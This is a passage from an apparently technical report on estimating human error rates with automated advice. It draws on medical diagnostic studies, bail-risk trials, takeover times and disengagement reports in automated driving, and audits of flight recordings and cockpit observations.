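Disagreement over the right answer also affects how skilled people appear. *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (Rikhye, 2024) reports that dermatologists' measured accuracy was 91.5% on cases where a three-person panel all agreed and 61.6% where all three disagreed. The disputed cases were probably harder, but their "right answers" were also partly arbitrary because the three specialists disagreed. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that when the right answer is uncertain enough,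 an expert may score no better than someone who labels at random.

Leaving out disputed cases makes the score less ambiguous but removes many of the cases where people might most want advice. In the knee experiment, most of the AI's apparent benefit came from the 23 uncertain images. An analyst who must keep such cases should report *a* under each plausible way of scoring them, as in the table.

### Different standards and hindsight

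Researchers sometimes determine the right answer with a better test in some cases than in others. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* cites PIOPED, a study of a lung scan for blood clots. Of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans, 57 had angiography, the definitive test. The other 74 counted as healthy if no clot became evident during follow-up. Using the better test mainly for patients with positive scans makes the scan look better at both finding clots and ruling them out.

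Hospitals easily create the same problem with AI advice. If a clinician overrides the AI's "no disease", the patient gets a biopsy, but if the clinician agrees, the advice counts as correct as long as the patient never comes back. Biopsies find mild disease that would not have brought the patient back, so overrides seem to catch a larger share of the AI's misses than they really do, and *a* comes out too low.

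Follow-up and expert judgement can also measure different things. In LungIMPACT, follow-up found 53 cancers in patients whose X-rays the AI had classed as abnormal and the human reporter had classed as normal. But Woznitza and colleagues knew of only a few cases in which the reporter had made a definite error. All 53 should count in a risk model that estimates how often the team fails to detect cancer, but most of them may not count in one that estimates how often people miss something they could reasonably have seen.

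Hindsight makes it harder to judge whether a decision was reasonable at the time. A reviewer who knows where the tumour grew can find a faint shadow on the earlier X-ray, and one alert among forty looks obvious after the patient has died. Incident reviewers are therefore likely to call a decision an error even when few people could have avoided it. A hospital can reduce this bias by hiding the outcome, showing reviewers only what the clinician could see, and mixing in similar cases that ended well.

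### Decisions that hide the outcome

Sometimes a decision prevents anyone from learning whether it was right, which is called the selective labels problem. If a doctor accepts a false sepsis alarm and gives antibiotics, the patient gets better, and it looks as if the treatment worked. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives the examples of a lender, who learns about repayment only from approved applicants, and a judge, who learns about reoffending only from defendants released before trial.

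Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, found a partial solution in a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. A formula-based risk score recommended either cash bail or release without it, and the researchers randomized which cases came with the score. A wrong decision is either releasing someone who then offends or setting bail for someone who would have done no harm. Nobody can count the second kind directly, but it equals all the harmless people minus the harmless people released. So

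error rate = share who are harmless + share released who offend − share released who do not

The first term is unknown, but randomization makes it the same on average with and without the score, so it cancels when the two error rates are subtracted. Suppose that in 1,000 cases without the score, a judge releases 700 people, of whom 140 offend. In 1,000 cases with the score, the judge releases 650, of whom 115 offend. There are 25 fewer harmful releases and 25 more needless bail decisions with the score, so the error rate is unchanged, even though its value is unknown. In the real trial, showing the score also left the judge's error rate unchanged. Following the score alone would have produced more errors for missed court dates and new violent crime, two of the three outcomes.

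The same reasoning gives the ratio of *a* to the unaided rate *u* on cases where the score wrongly recommends release. Randomization makes the number of these cases about equal in two groups of the same size. If the judge releases 30 of these defendants with the score and 20 without it, the wrong advice multiplied the error rate by 1.5. This works only if the score affects defendants' behavior solely through the judge's decision, so defendants shouldn't know whether the judge saw it.

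Without randomization, the problem is harder because a judge may act on unrecorded information. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives only ranges for this case. A single estimate requires assuming that the recorded information accounts for who was released and that everyone had some chance of release.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Main cost | Main assumption |
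|---|---|---|
| Blinded expert panel | Several experts' time for each case | Experts can work out the right answer from what they see |
| Random audit of agreed cases | Many reviews that find nothing wrong | The audit itself is accurate |
| Long follow-up | Years of waiting and links to registries | Disease found later was already detectable |
| Latent class model | Data from different populations | The sources make mistakes independently |
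| Bounds | An answer that may be too wide to use | Very little |

For most hospitals, a random audit of agreed cases is the best place to start because it avoids guessing why some patients got follow-up. In the worked example, auditing 1,960 agreed cases instead of 490 would narrow the interval for *a* from 62–92% to about 75–89%. If the AI produces a risk score, the hospital can audit more of the cases near its threshold and give each one a smaller weight in the estimate. But a hospital can't biopsy healthy people for an audit, so it will often have to rely on a blinded panel, with all the limits of expert judgement.

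Long follow-up can find disease that a panel would miss on the original image. In breast screening, researchers can follow up by counting cancers that appear between screening rounds, but many don't. Of the 13 studies in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of ways to integrate AI, only seven linked negative screens to a cancer registry. The other six counted only cancers found at screening. The vendor may also have replaced the software by the time follow-up is complete.

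A latent class model treats the right answer as unknown and estimates it together with the error rates. *Ensemble‐based label adjudication (EBLA)* describes Hui and Walter's version, which needs two tests in populations with different rates of disease. With two populations, the six unknowns are the rate of disease in each population and each test's rates of misses and false alarms. The results in each population supply three independent proportions, so there are just enough data to solve for all six.

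The calculation works only if the two tests make mistakes independently given the patient's true condition. This assumption clearly fails when the clinician has seen the AI's answer. Many of the misses they share would count as evidence that the patient was healthy, and the estimate of *a* would be too low. The method is better suited to estimating *u* from clinicians who read without seeing the AI, although the same cases may still be hard for both.

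Bounds avoid these assumptions but can be very wide. In the worked example, the data alone allow any *a* from 20% to almost 100%. If the hospital assumes that diseased patients were between one and five times as likely as healthy ones to get follow-up, the range narrows to 50–83%.

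## Takeover times and disengagement reports from automated driving

In driving data, it is usually clear what the right response was. When an automated car heads for a stopped vehicle, nearly everyone agrees that someone should brake or steer, and sensors record when the driver did. Researchers can also stage the same emergency for many drivers.

The framework for advice also applies to driving. A takeover request is an automated prompt, usually a sound or a message, for the driver to resume control. The prompt is right, so a driver who responds too late adds to *b*, the right-advice error rate. If the car fails without a prompt, the missing prompt counts as wrong advice, and a driver who doesn't notice the failure makes an omission error, which adds to *a*.

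The driver's job depends on the car's level of automation, as defined by the engineering body SAE International. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road the whole time. At Level 3, the driver may do something else until the car signals them to take over. Levels 4 and 5 don't rely on a driver to take over.

### From response times to an error probability

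Takeover time is the time between the prompt (or the emergency itself) and the driver's first action, such as braking or steering. The driver fails if it exceeds the time available. To turn a set of takeover times into an HEP, an analyst needs the whole distribution. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve, is a common choice because most people respond within a few seconds and a few take much longer. With median *m* and log standard deviation *s*, the probability of taking longer than *t* seconds is

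HEP = 1 − Φ(ln(t/m) / s)

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations. Take a median of 2.5 s and a log standard deviation of 0.5. For a 7 s budget, ln(7/2.5) is 1.03, and dividing by 0.5 gives 2.06. About 2% of a normal distribution lies above that, so the HEP is 0.02. It rises to 0.08 for a 5 s budget and falls to 0.003 for 10 s.

These inputs are close to what experiments have found. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants and 520 mean takeover times. The overall mean was 2.72 s. In the 14 studies used to compare means with medians, the mean was about 1.12 times the median. A lognormal distribution has that ratio when *s* is 0.48.

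The average alone isn't enough to calculate an HEP. Suppose two groups of drivers both average 2.8 s, but *s* is 0.3 in one and 0.7 in the other. With a 7 s budget, the HEP is below 0.001 in the first group and about 0.05 in the second. Zhang and colleagues found that slower averages tend to come with wider spreads (a correlation of 0.82), so an average gives some information about the slow drivers. But they warn that crashes may come from extreme cases, such as a sleeping driver, and that their results can't show how likely a crash is. The lognormal curve above puts only about 1 driver in 6,000 beyond 15 s, and there is no reason to think sleeping drivers follow it.

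The time available is also shorter than the time to impact, because steering or braking takes some of that time. If avoiding the obstacle takes 2 of the 7 seconds, the HEP is 0.08 rather than 0.02.

### People hurry when they have to

The calculation so far assumes that drivers respond at the same speed whatever the budget, which is wrong. Zhang and colleagues found that people given more time take more time, probably because they check the mirrors and settle into position first. They cite a review by Eriksson and Stanton that gives average takeover times for the four most common budgets. The next table compares the HEP based on each of those averages with the HEP from a fixed median of 2.5 s, using *s* = 0.5 throughout:

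| Time budget | Average takeover time | HEP from that average | HEP from a fixed 2.5 s median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 1.14 s | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| 4 s | 2.05 s | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| 6 s | 2.69 s | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 7 s | 3.04 s | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The two methods give similar results at 6 and 7 s but very different results at 3 s. An analyst who measures takeover times in a relaxed scenario and applies them to an emergency will predict far too many late responses.

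The 0.01 for a 3 s budget is surely too low, though. Drivers who never reacted don't appear in the reported averages, and a collision cuts off any response slower than the budget. The people who failed are therefore missing from the data used to estimate how many people fail. A better calculation counts them separately:

HEP = n + (1 − n) · P(T > t)

Here *n* is the share of drivers who never respond, and P(T > t) is the probability that the others respond too late. If 3% of drivers never respond and 2% of the rest respond too late, the HEP is 0.049, more than double the 0.02 from the curve alone.

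In several of the experiments in the meta-analysis, drivers who had little time or a heavy mental load reacted quickly but hazardously, with severe braking or steering. A short takeover time may mean only that the situation was urgent. Liang (2025), discussing the same meta-analysis, notes that drivers with longer time budgets take over more slowly but better. A risk model therefore needs a measure of whether the driver avoided the danger, and takeover time is only a partial substitute.

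### What changes the takeover time

Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same experiment, which gives better evidence of cause and effect. Drivers holding a device such as a phone took 1.33 s longer on average to take over. In a few studies, a sound or vibration shortened response times by about 1.4 s compared with a visual message alone. They found no consistent effect of age, perhaps because older drivers are more cautious and take over even when they don't strictly need to.

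Practice is the most important of these effects for an HEP. Drivers took over about 1 s faster the second time, and 92 of the 129 studies tested the same people in several conditions. Owners of reliable cars may go months between takeovers, so their takeovers are more like the first trial. If the median for a first takeover is 3.5 s instead of 2.5 s, the HEP for a 7 s budget rises from 0.02 to 0.08.

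Only 5 of the 129 studies used a real car. Zhang and colleagues think simulators probably show the direction of an effect correctly but may not give accurate times, since drivers who can't be hurt have less reason to hurry. Researchers also define the driver's response in different ways. Some count any touch of the pedals or wheel, while others require the driver to turn the wheel 2 degrees or press the brake pedal 10% of the way.

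Earlier reviews tried to derive design rules from results like these. One concluded that less than 7 s is too short for a fully distracted driver, and another that 10 s seems adequate. Neither rule includes a failure probability, so an analyst would still have to estimate one. Most of the evidence also concerns *b*, because only 34 of the 520 averages came from conditions without a takeover request.

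### When the car fails without warning

In a silent failure, the automation stops driving safely without alerting the driver. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020) studied these failures in a driving simulator. In each 15-second trial, the car drove itself around a bend until a steering error made it drift toward the edge of the road, sometimes quickly and sometimes almost imperceptibly. Drivers pulled a paddle behind the wheel to take over.

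Mole and colleagues measured how much time remained, when drivers took over, before the car would have left the road. This margin averaged 0.33 s plus 0.36 s for each second between the start of the failure and the moment the car would have left the road. If that interval was 4.7 s, drivers took over about 2.7 s after the failure began, with about 2.0 s to spare. With each extra second, drivers therefore took over about 0.64 s later but had about 0.36 s more to spare.

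A listening task that loaded drivers' memory reduced the margin by only 0.1 s. It also made response times about 10% more variable and steering corrections about 12% weaker, effects that the average time alone would not show.

About 61% of the predicted variation in the margin came from differences between trials by the same driver, and 35% came from differences between drivers. A company therefore couldn't remove most of the risk by screening out slow drivers, and one good response from a driver is only weak evidence that the next will be good.

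Drivers left the road in only 0.25% of trials, but that figure is a poor estimate of *a* for ordinary driving. Something went wrong with the steering in every trial, and drivers had only the listening task to distract them from watching for it. On the road, people watch less closely when failures are rare. The simulator also treated the car as a single point, so a driver counted as leaving the road only when roughly half of a real car would have crossed the edge. Mole and colleagues predict high rates of unsafe outcomes in plausible real failures.

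*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018) reports three test-track experiments in which 106 drivers supervised highly reliable automation in real cars for 30 minutes. The vehicle ahead then moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary object. Reminders to supervise the car kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28%) still crashed while looking at the object, despite explicit instructions about the automation's limits.

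This is close to a direct measurement of *a*, with a 95% interval of about 0.19 to 0.39. Each driver met one conflict after half an hour without trouble, so drivers had little practice or reason for suspicion that could have lowered the figure. However, it applies to only one kind of conflict, and the automation didn't necessarily cause all 21 crashes. Finding out how many it caused would also require *u*, the crash rate among people who meet the same object while driving themselves.

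According to Victor and colleagues, the drivers saw the object but crashed because their expectations were wrong and they didn't realize they had to act. More time may not help someone who is waiting for the car to brake. Suppose 20% of drivers wait like this and the rest follow the lognormal curve from the first example. With a 7 s budget, the HEP is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.02, or about 0.22. Doubling the budget to 14 s lowers it only to 0.20.

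In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and Dozza (2021) examined whether having hands on the wheel matters at all. A car maker can check for hands on the wheel much more easily than it can check whether the driver understands that the car won't stop.

A newer simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, includes the comparison with manual driving. Drivers using Level 2 automation made their first relevant manoeuvre later than manual drivers and came closer to a collision. Most drivers acted before a hazard became urgent when driving manually. The result supports the view that *a* exceeds *u* for such hazards, though a delay isn't an error rate.

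Researchers can make planted failures more realistic by copying real ones. For *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, researchers drove cars with Volkswagen's Travel Assist and Tesla's Autopilot along a winding country road and recorded what the systems did. They used the recordings to program a simulated car that drifted into the oncoming lane. In a second scenario, the car braked for no reason. Paired scenarios like these can provide separate human error rates for when a system fails to act and when it acts wrongly.

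### What a disengagement report counts

California has produced the best-known road data on people taking over from automated cars. From 2014, the state required companies testing these vehicles to report "disengagements" every year. *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, in the California Code of Regulations, defined a disengagement as a deactivation of the autonomous mode after the technology detected a failure, or because safe operation required the driver to take over. Companies also had to state whether the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger initiated it.

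The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) describes the disengagement reports for the year to November 2025, during which test cars covered more than 9 million miles. The reports excluded Level 2 systems and cars already operating under deployment permits.

The California DMV says it did not design disengagement reports for comparing companies, but people often divide miles by disengagements and treat the result as a safety score. *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*, a press release from the campaign group Consumer Watchdog, gives fewer than 700 miles per disengagement for Nuro, nearly 20,000 for Waymo and 60,000 for Zoox. The companies drive in different places, and one may tell its test drivers to take over at the slightest doubt, which would give it a worse score than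 a less cautious company with identical software.

Miles per disengagement is even less useful as a human error rate. A disengagement, like an override in a hospital log, may well have been the right decision. When a driver should have taken over but didn't, there is no disengagement to count, and there may be no record at all if nothing happens.

An invented example shows how missing data can distort the error rate. Test drivers take over 1,000 times, and a review finds that 300 of those takeovers were necessary. In 6 other cases, the driver should have taken over but didn't, and the car crashed. Dividing 6 by all 1,006 events gives an error rate of 0.6%, but the denominator should be the 306 times the driver needed to act, which gives 2%. If another 30 missed takeovers ended harmlessly, the rate would be 36/336, or 11%.

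Even a large sample of disengagements doesn't give a success rate for test drivers. *Mixed-Effects Model to Assess the Effect of Disengagements on Speed* cites an analysis by Boggs and colleagues of 159,840 California disengagements and 124 crashes. The ratio is about 1,300 to 1, but many disengagements may have been unnecessary, and some of the crashes may have been another driver's fault. Only disengagements that the system initiated resemble takeover requests, and Boggs and colleagues stressed the need to separate these from the ones that people initiated.

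Test drivers also differ from ordinary drivers because their job is to watch the road and the automation and be ready to take over at once. Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, found that test drivers' average reaction time in the early California reports was 0.83 s, less than a third of the average in the meta-analysis. Assuming the same spread as before, this average gives an HEP of about 1 in 16,000 for a 5 s budget, compared with 1 in 12 for the drivers in the first example. Part of the gap may come from how companies measured reaction times, but analysts should not use the test drivers' figure for ordinary drivers.

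Ordinary owners also disengage for different reasons. In *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, Tesla users describe the system warning them or switching itself off because it hadn't detected their hands on the wheel. One user stopped using the automation for about a month after it braked hard on an interstate in perfect weather. If people stop using a system after seeing it make mistakes, the miles still driven with it come disproportionately from people who trust it.

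### California's new rules

California has dropped disengagement reports. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because they included precautionary and routine interventions. The replacement rules took effect on April 28, 2026. According to the DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), monthly reporting was to begin on August 26, and the first quarterly reports were due by September 30.

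California DMV's *Order to Adopt* now requires companies that test automated vehicles with a driver to report each time the driver takes over because of a system failure, meaning a malfunction that keeps the automation from driving reliably. Companies must give the date, time, location and cause of each takeover, along with monthly mileage. They must report a failure even if their simulations predict that nothing bad would have happened. They must also report hard braking by the automation on faster roads.

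The new numerator is cleaner because it excludes precautionary takeovers, but it still counts only takeovers that happened. A failure that the driver misses is reported only if a crash or another reportable event follows. The standard report also has no field for the driver's response time, though the department can demand up to 30 seconds of sensor data from before a failure. Its staff could use that data to work out when the problem began and how long the driver took to act.

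The most useful change for human error data may be the new reporting requirement for Level 3 cars already on sale. Once manufacturers receive notice that the person in the driver's seat took over after a system failure, they must report it. These drivers are ordinary users rather than paid test drivers. For privately owned cars, manufacturers don't have to give the time or place, which will make it hard to match a takeover with a later crash report.

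### Crash reports without mileage

Crash reports can reveal some of the failures that takeover records miss. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required makers and operators of automated vehicles to report certain crashes since 2021 under its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. Under the current version, in effect since June 16, 2025, a company must report a crash involving a Level 2 system that was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash if someone died or went to hospital, an air bag deployed, or the car hit a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian. For Levels 3 to 5, the order also covers some crashes with only property damage.

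The 30-second window helps researchers study takeovers. If a driver resumes control 5 seconds before impact, the crash still counts, so a company can't exclude a late takeover on the grounds that the automation was off. But the window also includes crashes in which the driver had been in full control for 25 seconds and made an unrelated mistake.

The main problem is that companies don't have to report how many cars they have on the road or how far those cars travel, so the crash reports alone don't give crash rates. NHTSA also warns that a company whose cars send data automatically may report more crashes simply because it learns about more of them. Suppose one company reports all 50 of its crashes over 500 million miles, while another reports 10 over 100 million miles but never learns of 30 more. The first company reports five times as many crashes, and the two have the same reported crash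 rate, but the first company's true rate is a quarter of the second's. California's new mileage reports don't supply the missing mileage for Level 2 cars, because the state's rules cover only Level 3 and above.

Even perfect mileage data would not give *a*. For silent failures, the crash rate depends on three things:

crashes per mile = silent failures per mile × *a* × P(crash | driver doesn't act in time)

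Suppose there is one such crash per 5 million miles, and every uncorrected failure leads to a crash. That crash rate could result from the car failing once every 10,000 miles and drivers missing 1 failure in 500 (*a* = 0.002), or from the car failing once every million miles and drivers missing 1 in 5 (*a* = 0.2).

The reports are still worth reading individually, because an analyst can find failures in them that nobody thought to include in a simulator. NHTSA described them in a May 2026 notice as a primary source of information about possible defects. The narrative often explains what the driver did, but companies can ask to keep it confidential.

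### From driving to decisions

Driving results carry over best to tasks where the AI will act unless somebody stops it before a deadline, such as reactor automation that works under management by exception. The calculation is the same, but the times have to come from the new task.

A hypothetical infusion pump will change a patient's drug dose in 60 seconds unless a nurse intervenes. In the simulated ward described earlier, physicians said they would let 17% of dangerous doses go ahead. If nurses let the same share go ahead and take a median of 20 seconds to stop the rest, with a log standard deviation of 0.8, they would be too late for about 8.5% of the doses they tried to stop. The wrong-advice error rate is then 0.17 + 0.83 × 0.085, or 0.24. Allowing 2 minutes would reduce it to about 0.18, and most of the remaining errors would come from nurses who saw no reason to intervene.

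Takeover times are almost irrelevant to a radiologist with no fixed deadline. The test-track result is more relevant because it shows that people can look straight at a problem and still leave it to the automation, but its 28% figure shouldn't go into a model of image reading. A driver can see from the car's drift that something is wrong, whereas a missed tumour stays where it is on the screen. But the radiologist can look again, while the driver had only seconds. These differences push *a* in opposite directions, and driving data can't show which one matters more.

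## Flight data recordings and cockpit observation audits

Airlines know how many flights they operate, so aviation has the denominator needed to calculate error rates, which US crash reports on driving automation lack. Aviation also has two kinds of records that cover uneventful flights. In flight data monitoring, software searches the measurements recorded on every flight for predefined deviations from normal. In a line operations safety audit, a trained observer rides in the cockpit on ordinary flights and notes what went wrong and how the crew handled it.

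These data concern conventional automation, not AI. The systems are mostly the autopilot, the autothrottle (which controls engine power) and the flight management system (a computer that guides the aircraft along a route the pilots have entered). In many of the errors, pilots gave a wrong instruction to a system that then worked properly. These errors belong to neither *a* nor *b*, because the pilots had received no advice.

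### Finding errors in flight recordings

In vertical speed mode, an autopilot holds the rate of climb constant, even if the aircraft loses airspeed as a result. In 2004, the crew of Pinnacle Airlines Flight 3701 climbed to 41,000 feet in this mode, arrived with far too little airspeed in reserve, and crashed. US investigators called the choice of mode a misuse of automation, according to the *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013), a review by US regulators and industry.

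An airline's analysts could look for the same error on other flights by writing a rule such as "vertical speed mode, above 30,000 feet, airspeed more than 15 knots below target for 10 seconds" (these limits are invented). Software applies the rule to every flight, and an analyst checks each hit for a faulty sensor or another cause besides crew error. Dividing the confirmed events by the number of high-altitude climbs in that mode gives a rate per opportunity. Newer aircraft usually record the active mode, so the software can also count these climbs.

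That rate covers only errors that grew large enough to exceed the limits. If a pilot picks the wrong mode and corrects it five seconds later, the software flags nothing. Recordings also don't show what the crew intended. When a pilot enters the wrong departure route before takeoff, the aircraft follows that route precisely, and the flight looks normal unless someone compares it with the clearance from air traffic control.

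Unnoticed mode changes are harder to count. The autopilot sometimes changes mode without a command, for example when the aircraft can't keep to the programmed descent path. Software can find each change and time the crew's next action, much as driving researchers measure takeover times. But this timing can't establish whether the crew noticed the change, because pilots may see it and accept it without acting, or act for another reason.

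Recordings work best where a written rule defines the correct action. Airlines set measurable limits for a stable approach, and a crew outside them is generally expected to abandon the landing and go around. In the audit data that the working group used, 3% of unstable approaches ended in a go-around, 87% in a landing within all limits, and 10% in a safe landing that exceeded a limit, such as touching down slightly long. The error probability is therefore 0.97 if continuing the approach counts as the error, and 0.10 if only an out-of-limits landing does. An airline could calculate both from its own recordings without placing an observer in the cockpit.

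### What an observer writes down

According to Klinect, Murray and colleagues (2003), the audits assume that crews meet problems and make errors every day, and that what matters is how they manage them. Observers therefore code threats, errors and "undesired aircraft states". A threat is a problem the crew didn't cause, such as a storm or a dispatcher's wrong fuel figure. An error is a mistake the crew makes. An undesired aircraft state is a position, speed or setting that results from the crew's actions and reduces safety.

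*Defensive Flying for Pilots* (Merritt and Klinect, 2006) describes a crew that programs an approach to runway 26R instead of 26L. A cockpit observer would code the wrong entry as an error, note that the crew's cross-check missed it, and code an undesired state once the aircraft started flying toward the wrong runway. Dividing the number of flights with such an entry by the number observed gives an error rate per flight. A risk model needs both this rate and the share of these errors that crews never caught.

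To catch a mode change that the crew hasn't noticed, the observer can watch the display and listen for a callout, which some airlines require for every change. But a pilot can call out the new mode and still be surprised by what the aircraft does next. The working group found in the observers' narratives that correct callouts and cross-checks did not completely protect crews from mode confusion. If the observer also misses the change, nobody counts it.

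### How many errors crews caught

Merritt and Klinect summarize 4,532 flights at 25 airlines, observed between 2002 and 2006. About 80% of flights had at least one crew error, and the average was three. Crews failed to detect or respond to about 45% of all errors. On about 7% of flights, the automation ended up incorrectly configured, such as with the wrong altitude still set after the cross-check.

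The 7% leaves out errors that crews caught in time, but the published percentages allow a rough estimate of the total. Observers recorded 13,675 errors of all kinds. About 25% of these were "mismanaged", meaning they led to another error or an undesired state, and 16% of the mismanaged errors involved automation, which gives about 550 mismanaged automation errors, or one for every eight flights.

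The working group, which had audit data from 9,155 flights, reports that 37% of automation errors led to another error or an undesired state. If the same share held in the earlier audits, crews made about 1,500 automation errors on the 4,532 flights, or about one for every three flights. This rate covers more than mode selection, because the audits put wrong modes in the same category as wrong altitudes, speeds and headings.

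Crews detected and acted on 52% of the automation errors in the working group's data before they led to anything further. If all of these stayed harmless, another 11% were harmless even though nobody dealt with them in time. Automation errors that crews didn't catch therefore had consequences about three-quarters of the time (37 of 48). In Merritt and Klinect's data, the equivalent share for errors of all kinds is at most 56% (25 of 45). The gap is plausible because a skipped callout often changes nothing, while the autopilot will act on a wrong altitude.

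The figures in these audits closest to *a* are the mismanagement rates for threats. A threat counts as mismanaged if it leads to a crew error, so these rates, like *a*, are conditional error probabilities. Merritt and Klinect put the rate at 13% for aircraft threats, a category that includes automation faults. By their percentages, observers saw about 2,500 aircraft threats, and about 320 of them led to crew errors.

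An analyst still shouldn't use 0.13 for wrong AI advice. The category also includes engine trouble and equipment that the crew knew was broken before departure, and many of these problems come with a warning. A separate rate for errors in the load sheet, which lists the aircraft's weight and balance, would be more useful because a wrong load sheet looks like a correct one, and the crew has to find the mistake themselves.

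The errors are also not independent. Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs* describes audit data in which flights where crews deliberately departed from procedure more often also had more mismanaged errors, but about the same number of threats. Harder flights therefore don't seem to explain the difference. Some crews are more error-prone than others, or fly for airlines that tolerate shortcuts, so confidence intervals need to be wider, as with the HuREX counts.

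### Combining recordings with observation

In an invented example, observers see a mode-selection error on 12 of 400 flights (3%), while the same airline's recordings flag 40 related events in 100,000 flights. At the observers' rate, crews would have made the error on 3,000 of those flights, so the recordings flagged only about 1.3% of the errors (40/3,000).

An error rate calculated from the recordings alone would be 0.0004 per flight, which is 75 times too low. The audit gives a better rate but can't show how it changes from month to month. Using both, the airline can multiply the number of events flagged in its recordings by 75 to estimate how many errors its crews are making now.

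The multiplier is imprecise. The 95% interval for 12 in 400 is about 1.6% to 5.2%, so the share of errors that leave a trace could be anywhere from 0.8% to 2.6%. The calculation assumes that mode-selection errors caused all 40 events and that both samples cover the same kinds of flight. The multiplier also stops being valid once the airline changes the limits in its software. If crews get quicker at catching their errors, flagged events will fall even if the number of errors stays the same.

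Recordings can also supply a better denominator for the audit, because an observer could hardly count every button press while watching the crew. Suppose the airline's recordings show that pilots select a mode about 20 times per flight. The 400 observed flights then contain about 8,000 opportunities, and the HEP is 12/8,000, or about 0.0015 per selection.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, suggests a simpler combination in *Line Operations Safety Audits* (2006). If an audit finds many unstable approaches, the airline can tighten its procedures and, until the next audit, use recordings to check whether crews follow them. The FAA recommends repeating the audit after three years.

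### Voluntary reports and accidents

Pilots can explain what they meant to do, which recordings don't show. In one voluntary report that the working group reviewed, a crew selected airspeed instead of heading and missed the radio beam that lines an aircraft up with the runway. The flight's recording could show the missed turn, but not that the crew had meant to select heading.

These reports can't give an error rate per flight, however, because there is no count of the flights they were drawn from. The working group searched a US reporting system by keyword, then selected and read 734 reports filed from 2001 to 2007. About 60% of them involved an error in using the flight management computer, and nearly 60% involved an aircraft straying sideways from its route. The working group traced a cluster of these deviations around late 2005 to new satellite-era departure routes at Atlanta and Dallas/Fort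 Worth. The airports then withdrew the routes for a time to fix the problems.

The reporting rate for events flagged in recordings is a poor guide to the missing denominator, because pilots are almost certainly more likely to report those events than other errors. If pilots had filed reports on 10 of the 40 flagged events in the invented example, the reporting rate for those events would be 25%, which would be too high for all 3,000 errors. A pilot who corrected a wrong mode within seconds has much less reason to file a report than one who strayed from an assigned altitude and may expect questions about it.

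Accident reports are more thorough, but they describe only flights that ended badly. Audits show how often the same problems occur on normal flights. Aircraft malfunctions appeared in 15% of the 26 accidents that the working group reviewed and in about 20% of normal flights, so their presence in an accident is weak evidence that they caused it. Failures to check the other pilot's inputs and actions appeared in almost 60% of the accidents, more than twice the share on audited flights.

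Even these comparisons depend on how errors were coded. Communication errors between pilots look far more common in accidents than in audits, but the working group counted missed callouts and briefings as communication errors, while the audits counted them only as procedural errors. The main text of the working group's report puts the share of accidents with mode selection errors at 27% (about 7 of the 26), but an appendix states that only two were identified. An analyst shouldn't rely on either number. Investigators may also lack the data to recognize a wrong mode selection, particularly if the crew did not survive.

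### Observed crews and their observers

Pilots may fly more carefully with an observer behind them. The FAA calls this "angel" performance, and tells airlines to promise confidentiality and let crews decline an observer. The promise should make behaviour more natural, but the right to refuse may remove some of the crews who would have made the most errors. Extra care and refusals would both make audited error rates too low. These effects can't be overwhelming, though, since crews still averaged three errors per flight while observed.

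An airline could measure how observation changes crews' behaviour by comparing recordings of audited flights with recordings of unobserved ones. Merritt and Klinect report unstable approaches on 5% of flights. If an airline's recordings show the same rate on unobserved flights, 400 audited flights should include about 20 unstable approaches. Finding only 8 would be good evidence that crews flew more carefully because they were being observed. A data custodian could make the comparison and release only the two totals, without naming any crew.

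The FAA recommends observing at least 50 flights per aircraft fleet. If crews make a mode-selection error on 3% of flights, observers have a 22% chance of seeing none in 50. A sample of that size can reveal common checklist problems but provides little information about rare errors.

Observers also have to agree on what they see. In the audits that Merritt and Klinect describe, observers train for five days, observe at least two flights, and then get individual feedback before continuing. Analysts later check the observers' codes against their written accounts, and airline experts review the results. Most data in medicine are collected and checked less carefully, but Merritt and Klinect don't report how often two observers code the same flight the same way.

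Observers' judgements appear to vary. The working group found that observers rated automation management as poor or marginal on 43% of flights with an automation error and 22% of flights without one. Some crews earned an "outstanding" rating before takeoff for little more than following the procedures. The observers came from the airlines under audit, so their idea of normal probably reflected local habits. For this reason, the FAA recommends that 10% to 20% of observers come from outside the airline.

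The audits depend on confidentiality, which also limits how researchers can use them. The LOSA Collaborative, a company, maintains the main audit archive, which passed 25,000 observations in 2016, but each airline controls access to its own data. The working group received totals and a sample of anonymous narratives, split by phase of flight. It couldn't follow a single crew from the gate to landing, or match a narrative to the coded threats and errors. It also failed to get broad access to flight recordings or to the reports that pilots file with their own airlines. Some airlines had become reluctant to share those reports after they were used in a civil lawsuit following an accident.

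### Using the method for AI advice

The threat-and-error format would suit AI advice. An observer in a clinic or control room could code a wrong recommendation as a threat, because it comes from outside the person. Recording whether the person's final decision was also wrong would then give *a*. The observer could also note whether the person looked at the evidence before or after seeing the advice, which a software log rarely shows. As in aviation, the log could provide the number of opportunities, while the observer studied a sample of them.

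These rates should not be applied outside the cockpit. Crews caught 52% of automation errors partly because they knew what they had meant to enter. A pilot cleared to 10,000 feet can check the display against that number, and a second pilot can do the same. A doctor reading an AI's diagnosis often has no such number and may be working alone. Pilots in the experiments with false engine alerts faced a problem closer to the doctor's.

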